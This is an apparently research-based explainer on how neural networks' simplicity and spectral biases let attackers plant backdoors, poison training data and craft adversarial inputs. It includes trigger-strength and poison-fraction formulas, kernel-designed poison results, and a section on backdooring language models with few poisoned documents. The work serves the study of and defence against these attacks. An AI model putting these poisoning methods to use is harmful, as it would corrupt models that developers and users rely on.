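# How attackers exploit a model's inductive biases, and whether secrecy or diversity protects it

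## What inductive biases are and what an attacker gains by knowing them

A machine learning system learns a rule from examples. To build an image classifier, for instance, engineers collect labelled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Many rules fit any finite set of labelled pictures but give different answers on other pictures. A system's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than another that fits its training data equally well.

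Every learning system needs an inductive bias, because without one it could memorize its examples but would have no basis for an answer about a new case. The bias creates a security problem because it is regular. If networks of a certain kind nearly always learn the same sort of rule, an attacker who knows this can work out beforehand where the rule will fail, and can arrange training examples or inputs to make it fail in a chosen way. How well a defender can remove this advantage, by keeping a model secret or by running models that differ from one another, depends largely on how widely these regularities hold.

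### Two rules for one data set

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small data set of pictures of stars and moons. In every training picture, a star appears at the top right or bottom left, and a moon at the top left or bottom right. A model could therefore classify the pictures by shape or by position alone. Both rules get every training picture right, and every new picture made the same way, so more data of this kind cannot distinguish between them. A picture with a star at the top left can, because the shape rule gives "star" and the position rule gives "moon".

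Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer network on the data, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when they moved the objects around, because it had learned the objects' positions. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have relied on position in this way. The architecture therefore supplies part of the bias, and the rest comes from the training data, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) and the optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights).

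Position in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not in the intended use. Shortcuts can arise without anyone planting them. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and then relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

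A broader term is preferred generalization, the way a model extends what it learned to cases that its training data left open. Every model has preferred generalizations, including harmless ones, and some are very odd. For example, standard image networks confidently label certain abstract patterns "guitar", though no person would. These networks are generalizing, but in a way nobody intended. An attacker can use such a consistent tendency to steer a model, whereas a model that failed at random on unfamiliar inputs would be unreliable but hard to steer.

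### Simplicity bias

To steer a network, an attacker has to predict which rule it will learn. The best-developed basis for such a prediction is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. A "linear" coordinate, with all positive examples on one side and all negative ones on the other, needs one piece. A "5-slab" coordinate, where the classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

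Their main synthetic data set has 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 with five bands, and any one of them predicts the label perfectly. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they broke a coordinate's link with the label by shuffling its values across the examples. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all the banded coordinates together changed neither its answers nor its confidence in them. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the linear coordinate and with no more examples.

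The image version places a handwritten digit above a photograph. The images in one class always show a zero above a car, and those in the other always show a one above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

The preference persisted even when the simple feature was the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear coordinate so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex coordinate (now with seven bands) still predicted all of them. Fully connected networks of six sizes relied on the noisy coordinate anyway and got about 5% of test cases wrong. A wide search over training settings did not change this.

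In the same paper, Shah and colleagues studied universal adversarial perturbations, small changes that each spoil a model's answers on almost any input. For a network trained on the digit-and-photograph images, 99.3% of the perturbation fell on the digit. On the synthetic data, the fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all had essentially the same perturbation. An attacker could therefore compute it on a surrogate model, their own stand-in for the target, and expect it to work on the target too. Researchers call this transfer. Combining several such networks in an ensemble did not remove the reliance on the simplest feature. All of these results come from data built to contain one cleanly separable easy feature, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that they extend to ordinary data.

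Shah and colleagues proved their effect only for networks with one hidden layer, on data with one linear coordinate, one three-band coordinate and noise in the rest. After a fixed number of training steps, the weight on the linear coordinate is larger than the weight on the banded one by a factor that grows at least roughly as the square root of the number of input dimensions. The banded weight barely moves from its random starting value. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) summarizes a 2023 proof that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on very wide networks with one hidden layer finds a function that depends only on a few linear combinations of the input coordinates.

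Most early proofs assumed data that a single straight cut can separate. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, dropped that assumption for two-layer networks that start from very small weights. Early in training, they proved, the units that matter line up with a few directions v, the ones that make the following quantity largest in absolute size:

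G(v) = (1/2n) · Σ yᵢ · max(0, v·xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the n training inputs and the yᵢ are their labels, +1 or −1. (The proof uses a slightly smoothed version of the maximum.) G measures how much more strongly a unit pointing along v responds to one class than to the other. G does not depend on the number of units in the network, so someone who held the training data could in principle work out the first features of such a network without knowing its size. For the last stage of training, their proof covers only data with an "exclusive or" pattern and rests on an assumption that they checked by experiment.

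Some of the bias is present before training starts. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how likely each function is to appear when one draws a network's weights at random and keeps only the draws that fit the training data. These probabilities agreed well with how often ordinary training finds each function.

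### How far the simplicity bias depends on the training recipe

The optimizer also affects a model's inductive biases considerably. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same using a small batch of examples at a time. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's step. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied data for which the best boundary between classes is bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learns both features and a bent boundary.

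They also trained networks on the digit-and-photograph images, where the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it 95% of the time. On the worst of four groups of test images, networks trained with SGD got 0.8% right and those trained with Adam got 14.2%. Adam weakens the bias, but much of it remains.

A weaker simplicity bias doesn't always help either, because the feature a network relies on depends on both the optimizer and the data. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, learns all features at about the same speed, whereas gradient descent learns them one after another, strongest first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. On identical data, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, and the one trained with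 Muon relied more on the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the network trained with Muon did better on images without it.

A model's inductive biases also depend on its architecture. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared Transformers, the architecture behind language models, with plain multi-layer networks on parity features, in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Longer bit strings make the feature harder to learn, and label noise makes it less predictive, so an experimenter can vary difficulty and predictiveness separately. The Transformers handled noise better than the plain networks but did worse on long parities, however well these predicted the label. The plain networks kept improving with more data. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting, and different training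 settings, so architecture may not explain the whole gap.

The amount of data has an effect that one can write down. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it looked for the shortest description of its training labels. A rule costs L bits to state, plus D extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions, so with N examples the total is L + N·D. A shortcut is cheap to state and predicts less well. The complex rule becomes the shorter description once

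N > (L_complex − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_complex)

As an invented example, if the complex rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per training example, the network switches to it at 50,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts the training labels just as well, the complex rule saves nothing, and no amount of data causes the switch. In experiments with coloured digits, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A large enough data set can also push a network past the robust rule to a still more complex one that exploits quirks of the training environment, so adding data does not always make the network safer.

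"Simple" has no agreed definition. Paren lists rival definitions, including the number of straight pieces, the number of parameters a model needs, the length of the shortest program, and low frequency. Paren expects them to agree in most practical cases. Low frequency has the most usable mathematics behind it.

### Spectral bias

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying parts of a target function before rapidly varying parts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, give the example of a network learning sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training its output is close to sin(x), and it learns sin(2x) later. They found the same order on two standard image data sets, using networks that included VGG16, a large convolutional model.

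The explanation comes from a simplified case. In a very wide network each weight needs to move only slightly, so the internal features stay nearly fixed during training. Theorists call this the lazy regime, as opposed to feature learning, in which the features adapt to the data. In the lazy regime a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel splits the network's error into separate components, each with a number called its eigenvalue. For component k, Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, give the error after training time t as

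ε_k(t) = ε_k(0) · exp(−ηλ_k t)

where η is the learning rate and λ_k the component's eigenvalue. Take two components whose eigenvalues differ tenfold, with ηλ equal to 0.1 per step for one and 0.01 for the other. After 23 steps the first error is down to 10% of its starting size and the second only to 79%. After 46 steps the figures are 1% and 63%. The second component needs 230 steps to reach 10%, and by then about a ten-billionth of the first error remains. A higher learning rate speeds up both and leaves the tenfold gap as it was. If training stops at step 46, the network has one pattern almost perfectly and has barely started on the other.

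Belis and colleagues point out that these components coincide with Fourier frequencies when the kernel depends only on the relative position of two inputs and the data are evenly spread. Real data are seldom evenly spread, so the components are not always waves. The kernel itself also changes once a network learns features. The formula explains why an order of learning exists, but it does not give the exact timing for a large modern model.

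Xu and colleagues use "frequency" to mean response frequency, which is how quickly the output of the function a network learns changes as its input changes. The parity function is an extreme case, because flipping any one of the bits it counts flips the answer, and networks generalize badly on it. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so fine stripes have a high frequency and a clear sky has a low one. People often confuse the two, which is understandable because *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) reports a low-to-high order of learning in studies of both kinds.

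The distinction matters for attacks. A faint checkerboard added to an image has the highest possible image frequency, yet a network can detect it with a weighted sum of pixels, using positive weights on the white squares and negative weights on the black. This sum rises steadily as the pattern gets stronger, so the function the network has to learn changes slowly and is easy to learn.

### Where an attacker can act

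The earliest point of attack is the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker changes training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The share of examples the attacker controls is called the poison fraction. The attacker may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In an availability attack, the attacker instead tries to make any model trained on the data fail on clean inputs. Because the poisoned examples fit many harmless rules as well as the harmful one, the attacker can't directly choose which rule the network learns and has to rely on its inductive bias to favour the harmful one. One way to do this is to plant a shortcut that is easier to learn than the real task.

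An attacker who controls the training code can change the bias itself by choosing the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer or the order of the training examples. Inspecting only the data would not reveal the attack, because every example and label can still be correct.

The last opening is the input to the finished model. The attacker can no longer influence what the model learned, so they look for inputs that it gets wrong. The universal perturbation of Shah and colleagues, for example, works by changing the one feature the model relies on. For such attacks, and for backdoors, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

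### What an attacker may know

An attacker gains the most from knowing a model's weights. With them, the attacker can compute how each change to an input changes the output, and hardly needs a theory of what networks tend to learn. An attacker who knows the architecture can build a surrogate model of the same design, and one who also knows the training data can train the surrogate on the same examples and look for shortcuts in them. General biases, such as simplicity bias and spectral bias, hold across many models, so an attacker who knows them can guess what a model has learned without having seen any part of it.

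Any outsider can learn about the general biases by reading published experiments or by training small networks and measuring them. What else an outsider can learn depends on what the developer discloses. A developer who releases a model openly discloses its weights and architecture, but often not its training data. One who keeps a model closed may disclose none of these, although an outsider can still guess that much of the training text came from the public web. An attacker may even be able to add to that text without knowing anything else about the model.

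When one feature was far simpler than its rivals, very different networks came to rely on it, so an outsider could have predicted the result without knowing the training recipe. The recipe mattered more when two features were close in simplicity. Dragutinović and colleagues found that changing the optimizer reversed whether a network relied on the digit or the pixel, so an outsider who did not know the optimizer would have had to guess.

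## Mathematical models of how much poison a backdoor needs

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually takes training examples of one class, adds a trigger to them and relabels them as another class. Changing more examples or making the trigger stronger takes more effort and makes the attack easier to notice. An attacker can partly make up for fewer examples with a stronger trigger. In mathematical models, how much stronger the trigger must be depends on whether the network adapts its internal features to the data.

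### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its clean data form two clouds of points, a source class centred on μ and a target class centred on −μ, with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise around each centre. The attacker picks a direction v of length 1 and a strength α, adds αv to a fraction π of the source class, and relabels these examples as the target class. This creates a third, mislabelled cloud centred on μ + αv. Because π here is a fraction of the source class only, π = 0.01 means that the attacker controls one in 200 training examples.

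Two distances describe the geometry, both measured in units of the noise. S is the distance from the midpoint between the classes to either centre. The best possible classifier gets a share Φ(S) of clean inputs right, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With S = 1.5, that is 93%. T is how far a trigger of strength 1 moves an input, so a trigger of strength α moves it by A = αT. If the trigger lies along one of the main axes of the noise, where the data have standard deviation s, then T = 1/s.

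Seddik and Seddik's formula is T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance of the noise. It makes T large in directions where the data vary little, although they describe T as large where the data vary a lot. The triggers that need the least poison therefore lie in directions where natural data hardly vary. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) similarly proved that, for linear classifiers trained with squared error, the most damaging trigger direction is the one with the least variance. They saw the same tendency in ResNet-18, a standard image network.

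The classifier is a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The classifier assigns x to the source class if f(x) is positive and to the target class if it is negative. Training minimizes the squared difference between f(x) and the label, which is +1 for source and −1 for target. Fixing β at zero gives an ordinary linear classifier, which represents the lazy regime. To represent feature learning, Seddik and Seddik set u to the direction of the trigger, corrected for the shape of the noise, and learn w, β and c through training.

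On clean data, training sets β to zero. The two clouds are mirror images, so the square of a coordinate along the trigger has the same distribution in both and says nothing about the class. Poisoning breaks the symmetry, because examples with a very large coordinate along the trigger now tend to have the target label. Training responds with a negative β, which lowers the score of any input that lies far out in the trigger direction. The neuron has become a trigger detector. Because it squares the coordinate, it also reacts to the trigger's exact negative, which the attacker never planted. (Khaddaj and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a backdoor is simply a strong feature of the training data, and this one is no exception.)

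### The two budget laws

A short calculation reproduces Seddik and Seddik's formulas for the limit of small π. It assumes the trigger is hidden, meaning its direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

Before poisoning, the classifier gives the centre of the source class a score of S²/(1+S²), which is 0.69 for S = 1.5. The poisoned labels call for −1, so the poison leaves a gap of (1+2S²)/(1+S²), or 1.69. Training closes part of this gap by putting weight on a feature that responds to the trigger. Suppose the trigger changes the feature's value by r, and the feature has variance σ² on clean data. The fraction of the gap that training closes is

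F = (π/2)r² / (σ² + (π/2)r²)

The term (π/2)r² is the benefit of using the feature, which comes only from the poisoned examples. The term σ² is the error that the feature's random variation adds on every clean input.

The linear classifier uses the coordinate along the trigger itself. The trigger shifts it by r = A and its variance is 1, so

F = πA² / (2 + πA²)

The quadratic neuron can use half the square of that coordinate. The trigger shifts this by r = A²/2 and its variance is 1/2, so

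F = πA⁴ / (4 + πA⁴)

The two regimes differ only in the fourth power. It arises because the detector's response and the weight that training gives the detector each grow with the square of the trigger's magnitude, and the two are multiplied together.

An input with the trigger goes to the target class with probability

Φ(−S + F·(1+2S²)/S)

For S = 1.5 and a success rate of 0.9, the expression in brackets must equal 1.28, which requires F = 0.76. The linear classifier reaches this when πA² = 6.29 and the quadratic neuron when πA⁴ = 12.57. Since A = αT, the trigger strengths are

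- without feature learning: α = (1/T)·(6.29/π)^(1/2)
- with feature learning: α = (1/T)·(12.57/π)^(1/4)

With T = 1 and π = 0.01, the attacker needs a trigger strength of about 25 without feature learning and 6 with it. At π = 0.0001, the attacker needs about 251 and 19. Cutting the poison a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger without feature learning and about three times stronger with it. An auditor who relied on lazy-regime theory would look for a trigger 13 times stronger than the one a feature-learning model needs at π = 0.0001.

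All these figures are limits for small π, and for the quadratic neuron the limit is only a rough approximation at π = 0.01. In the exact solution, a trigger of strength 6 succeeds only about 80% of the time, and reaching 90% requires a strength of about 7.7. At π = 0.0001, the limiting value of 19 gives about 89%. The linear law is accurate at π = 0.01.

Feature learning does not raise the highest success rate an attacker can reach, because F can't exceed 1. For small π, the maximum in both regimes is Φ((1+S²)/S), or 98.5% here. The attack also doesn't show up in clean accuracy, which changes only in proportion to π², because the poison makes one class slightly easier to recognize and the other slightly harder, and to first order the two effects cancel.

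Pointing u straight at the trigger is an idealization. In an image with thousands of pixels, a feature frozen at a random direction would hardly overlap with the trigger, which is why the lazy regime follows the linear law. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, at π = 0.1, its overlap with the ideal direction ranged from 0.95 for A = 4 to 0.64 for A = 16. These overlaps are large enough for the law that requires less poison, which applies once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), or 0.32 at π = 0.01.

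### How the laws fare on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws using pairs of classes from three image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the mean and covariance of each class pair, then drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron. These results confirm that the formulas hold for finite samples with realistic covariances, but they provide little evidence about the Gaussian assumption because the training points were not images. They tested π from 0.01 to 0.36, and the laws diverge most below that range.

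On the MNIST pair, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on the model with feature learning and 15% of the time on the linear model without it. The comparison is complicated by a difference in clean accuracy, which was 97% for the feature-learning model and 85% for the linear one, although the theory predicts equal accuracy. The linear model already got about 15% of inputs wrong without the trigger, so the trigger had almost no effect on it.

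At the same settings, the attack succeeded 95% of the time with feature learning and 7% with the linear model on Fashion-MNIST, and 53% and 33% of the time on CIFAR-10. On synthetic data it succeeded 8% of the time in both regimes, and a clear gap appeared only with stronger triggers (70% against 33% at α = 5). With more poison and a strong trigger (π = 0.05 and α = 5), the attack also succeeded against the linear model at least 97% of the time on all three image collections. Feature learning therefore matters much less to an attacker who can use that much poison and a strong trigger.

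The more persuasive check uses a full network instead of a single neuron. Seddik and Seddik trained the same network in the lazy regime and in the feature-learning regime. On all four data sets, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the feature-learning version at every poison fraction they tried.

### Whether the laws explain a near-constant number of poisoned documents

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a mechanism for an earlier finding about language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

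The laws account for only part of this. If the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the clean data grow, π shrinks, and so do πα² and πα⁴, so a trigger of fixed strength becomes less effective under both laws. If the attack in the worked example starts with 90% success and added clean data cut π to a twentieth of its original value, success falls to about 16% under either law. To keep it at 90%, the attacker would have to make the trigger 4.5 times stronger without feature learning and still 2.1 times stronger with it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and saw no such decline.

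The term σ² may explain the mismatch. The Gaussian model has noise in every direction, so a trigger detector always causes some error on clean inputs, and more clean data means more of that error. In a language model, the trigger can be a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text, so its detector has almost no variance on clean data. When σ² is zero, the formula gives F = 1 for any π above zero, regardless of the amount of clean data. This explanation is a conjecture for language models, but for simpler learners there is a theorem about triggers that natural data leave free.

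### Excess capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked when a learning problem allows a backdoor at all. Their answer depends on the problem's memorization capacity, which is determined by the rules a learner can choose from, the true rule, and the distribution of natural inputs. It is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the learner could label at will. This means that for each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, some available rule gives exactly those labels and still agrees with the true rule on natural inputs with probability 1.

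As an invented example, suppose that every natural image has a black border. A linear classifier can then put any weight on the border pixels without changing its output on natural images, and an attacker can exploit that freedom by brightening a border pixel. If inputs have d coordinates and natural data occupy only s dimensions, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least d − s. If natural data fill a solid convex region, linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin have a capacity of zero. Capacity can also come from rules that switch between the two labels more often than the task requires. Manoj and Blum give an example in which natural data cover a whole interval and the learner still has capacity for this reason.

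Their main theorem covers a learner that picks a rule with the fewest training errors, on a task where some rule makes none. An attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the memorization capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the permitted triggers can produce from source-class inputs. When it is, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension, V, is the largest number of points that the available rules can label in every possible way.

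The size of the clean data set does not appear in this expression, so in that respect the theorem fits the language-model finding better than the budget laws do. It fits worse on model size, because V grows with the number of weights in a network, whereas Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents for small and large models. For a large network, the expression is also far too big to be a useful estimate. It gives a sufficient number, and the number needed may be much smaller.

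The attacker in this theorem does not need to know the learner's inductive bias, because with enough poison, any rule that fits all the training labels will very probably have learned the backdoor. Manoj and Blum also show that if d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will work as the trigger, so the attacker does not need to know which dimensions the natural data occupy.

A capacity of zero rules out only those backdoors that the learner can fit without training errors. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the classes overlap, so every rule makes some errors, and a linear classifier learns a backdoor even though the natural data extend in every direction.

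Defenders cannot limit a modern network to only the capacity its task needs without hurting its performance. A milder defense is to restrict the learner to rules that separate the classes by a wide margin. Manoj and Blum proved that if the trigger is smaller than the margin and there is enough poison, no such rule fits the training data perfectly, so the failure to fit reveals the attack.

They extended this idea to adversarial training, in which the learner minimizes its error on the worst permitted modification of each example. A rule with low worst-case error is safe against the backdoor, and failure to find one is a sign that someone has corrupted the data. In their trials on MNIST, the worst-case training error rose with the share of poisoned examples. The defender must know in advance which triggers an attacker might use, and the minimization can require too much computation to carry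 out.

Manoj and Blum also proved that, under similar assumptions and with poison making up at most a sixth of the data, learning a backdoor-proof classifier and filtering out the poison are nearly the same problem. A method for either can be converted into a method for the other. Training safely on poisoned data is therefore not much easier than identifying the poisoned examples.

### Designing poison with kernels

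So far the attacker has added the same trigger to randomly chosen examples. Designing each poisoned example individually can achieve much more, but the direct method is very slow. The attacker would have to train a network on each candidate to judge it, and trace the effect of every pixel back through all the training steps to improve it.

Kernel approximations remove this obstacle. In the lazy regime, a network trained to the end with squared error behaves like kernel regression, whose prediction for a new input x is a formula:

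f(x) = yᵀ K(X,X)⁻¹ K(X,x)

X contains the training inputs, and y contains their labels. K(X,X) lists the similarity of every pair of training inputs, as measured by the neural tangent kernel, and K(X,x) lists the similarity of each training input to x. Because X includes the poisoned images, the attacker can calculate how changing one of their pixels would alter the prediction for an input with the trigger, without training a model on any candidate images.

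In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) used the neural tangent kernel to design poisoned images for a network that distinguishes trucks from deer in CIFAR-10, with faint stripes as the trigger. They trained a network on clean data, computed its kernel, chose promising starting images and then adjusted the pixels to minimize the error in the attacker's goal. Ten designed images gave an attack success rate of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten ordinary poisoned images. Thirty designed images reached 90.7%, about the same as 300 ordinary ones.

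The designed images contained a weaker version of the trigger than the one used at test time, which seems backwards. The reason is that kernel regression fits every training label exactly. Suppose a faint trigger is the only thing that separates a poisoned truck, labelled "deer", from a clean truck. The model must then change its output from one extreme to the other over a very small distance, and the steep slope carries over to the full trigger. In Hayase and Oh's approximation for a single poisoned example, the effect on a triggered input is

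2·⟨a, p⟩ / ‖p‖²

where p is the change that the faint trigger makes in the kernel's features, a is the change that the full trigger makes, and both leave out whatever the clean data already determine. Halving p halves the top of the fraction and quarters the bottom, so the effect doubles.

Flynn and colleagues found a related effect in classifiers that do not fit every label exactly. They kept the test-time trigger fixed, varied the strength of the training trigger, and proved that the model relies on the trigger most when the training trigger is moderately strong. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model can fit them with a small weight. It also improves clean accuracy, so making the training trigger too strong helps the defender. ResNet-18 behaved the same way on two classes of CIFAR-10.

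The linear formula of Seddik and Seddik has the same peak. The weight on the trigger direction is proportional to πA/(2 + πA²), which is largest at A = √(2/π), or about 14 for π = 0.01. Attack success keeps rising in their model only because they strengthen the test-time trigger along with the training trigger.

How much the attacker has to know depends on how well the kernel matches the target. When Hayase and Oh took the kernel from a network with random weights instead of trained ones, ten designed images had a success rate of only 11.3%. Using the kernel of an infinitely wide network raised this to 23.1%, barely better than ordinary poison. Both sets of images worked well against the kernel models they were designed for, so the weakness was in the transfer to a real network.

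Knowledge of the data mattered less. An attacker with a quarter of the training and validation images still reached 73.4%, compared with 96.3% for full knowledge in the same series. However, the paper's main results list 72.1% for full knowledge with the same number of images, so the size of the loss is unclear. The method also needs a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

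Hayase and Oh traced part of the vulnerability to the kernel. They ran the same optimization against the Laplace kernel, in which a training example's influence fades with distance. Ten poisoned images had a success rate of only 11%, even on the data used to design them, while a single image had a 100% success rate against the neural tangent kernel. Both models had 93% clean accuracy. Under the neural tangent kernel, a training example keeps its influence over distant inputs, so one poisoned image can affect a whole class.

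Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, had already used the same kind of formula for an availability attack. They changed the training images slightly, left the labels alone, and used the formula to find the most damaging changes. Their formula also includes the training time t:

f(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηK(X,X)t)) y

where η is the learning rate and I the identity matrix. The factor with the exponential is the order of learning from spectral bias in another form. By choosing t, the attacker decides at which stage of training the damage should take effect. With a small t, the method produced smooth, simple patterns.

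The choice of t had a large effect. ResNet-18 scored 91.9% on CIFAR-10 after training on clean images, 33.3% after training on images poisoned with t = 8, and 81.5% with t set to infinity. The infinite setting did less damage because it targets the very end of training, and developers usually stop before then.

Yuan and Wu computed their changes to the training images with kernels of infinitely wide networks, without using the target's architecture or weights. Hayase and Oh's backdoor failed with such a kernel. One plausible explanation is that Yuan and Wu altered every training image, so a kernel that roughly matched the target was good enough, while a backdoor that depends on ten images leaves little room for error. The number of images the attacker designs together also matters. In a version of Yuan and Wu's attack with a different kernel, designing each image's change separately left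 ResNet-18's accuracy at 89.8%, while designing the changes in groups of 4,000 images lowered it to 39.7%.

The attack loses most of its effect when the attacker controls only part of the data, because the network can learn the task from the remaining clean data. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) also found in experiments that several newer attacks of the same kind did more damage.

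## Proofs that training leaves networks open to crafted inputs

An attacker who can't alter the training data can still look for an adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give a different answer. A network is robust if its answers stay the same under every change up to some size. For some tasks no classifier can be both accurate and robust, which is one possible explanation for adversarial examples. Several theorems show that it can't be the only one, because they cover cases where a robust network fits the training data perfectly but gradient descent learns a fragile one.

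### An example with 100 clusters

Suppose the data form k clusters, half of them labelled positive and half negative. Each input has d coordinates, and each cluster's centre has length √d. The centres are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), so any two lie √(2d) apart. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, use a simple linear score to explain why networks trained on such data are fragile:

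s(x) = (1/d) · Σ y_q (μ_q·x)

Here μ_q is the centre of cluster q, and y_q is its label, +1 or −1. The score at each centre equals the cluster's label, so its sign classifies the centre correctly.

Now start at a positive centre, subtract 1/k of every positive centre and add 1/k of every negative one. Each of the k terms in the sum falls by 1/k, so the score drops from 1 to 0, and the slightest further shift flips the label. The shift consists of k orthogonal pieces of length √d/k, which gives it a total length of √(d/k). As a share of the distance between opposite clusters, that is

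√(d/k) / √(2d) = 1/√(2k)

or about 7% for k = 100. The shifted input still contains 99% of its own centre, along with 1% traces of the other 99. The score is fragile because it adds up all the traces.

A network can avoid this by giving each cluster its own unit with a threshold. In the robust network that Frei and colleagues construct, unit j computes max(0, 4(μ_j·x)/d − 2), which is 2 at its own cluster's centre and 0 at all the others. The shift lowers the active unit's output from 2 to 1.96. The other units stay at 0 because a 1% trace is far below their threshold.

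### Why training prefers the fragile network

The threshold requires larger weights. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with d orthogonal training points of length √d and one unit for each point. The unit for point x_j can compute max(0, 2(x_j·x)/d − 1) or max(0, (x_j·x)/d). Both versions give 1 at the unit's own point and 0 at the others. The second version has no threshold and its weights are half as large, but it leaves every training point exactly where all the other units start to respond. With d = 10,000, a shift of length 2.8 flips the simpler network's prediction, while no shift shorter than 50 flips the other's.

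Gradient descent favours small weights. Earlier work had proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input sum z, trained with the usual classification losses. Once such a network gets every training example right, further training turns its weights towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

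where θ contains all the weights and N(x) is the network's output. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put the boundary as far as possible from the data, so the same preference produces robustness. Vardi and colleagues proved that networks with two layers can behave in the opposite way. For nearly orthogonal training inputs, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the conditions is fragile. A single vector, the sum of the training inputs signed by their labels and scaled to a length of order √(d/m), flips the answers on all m of them. The result holds for any number of units and any starting weights.

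The theorem covers only the training examples, not new inputs, and it applies only to small data sets. For inputs in random directions, the number of examples m can be at most of order √d/log d, where d is the number of coordinates. Vardi and colleagues therefore tested larger synthetic data sets, with up to 1,000 coordinates and d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples had scores close to the lowest of any training example, and one small shift flipped all of these. Changing the number of units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice.

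Frei and colleagues extended the proof to new inputs and much larger training sets by assuming near-orthogonal cluster centres instead of near-orthogonal examples. The trained network classifies new examples correctly with high probability, but shifting them by order √(d/k) along the signed sum of the centres changes nearly all of its answers. If the clusters are tight, the same data allow a less vulnerable classifier. One that copies the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate, and fooling it takes a shift comparable to the distance between clusters.

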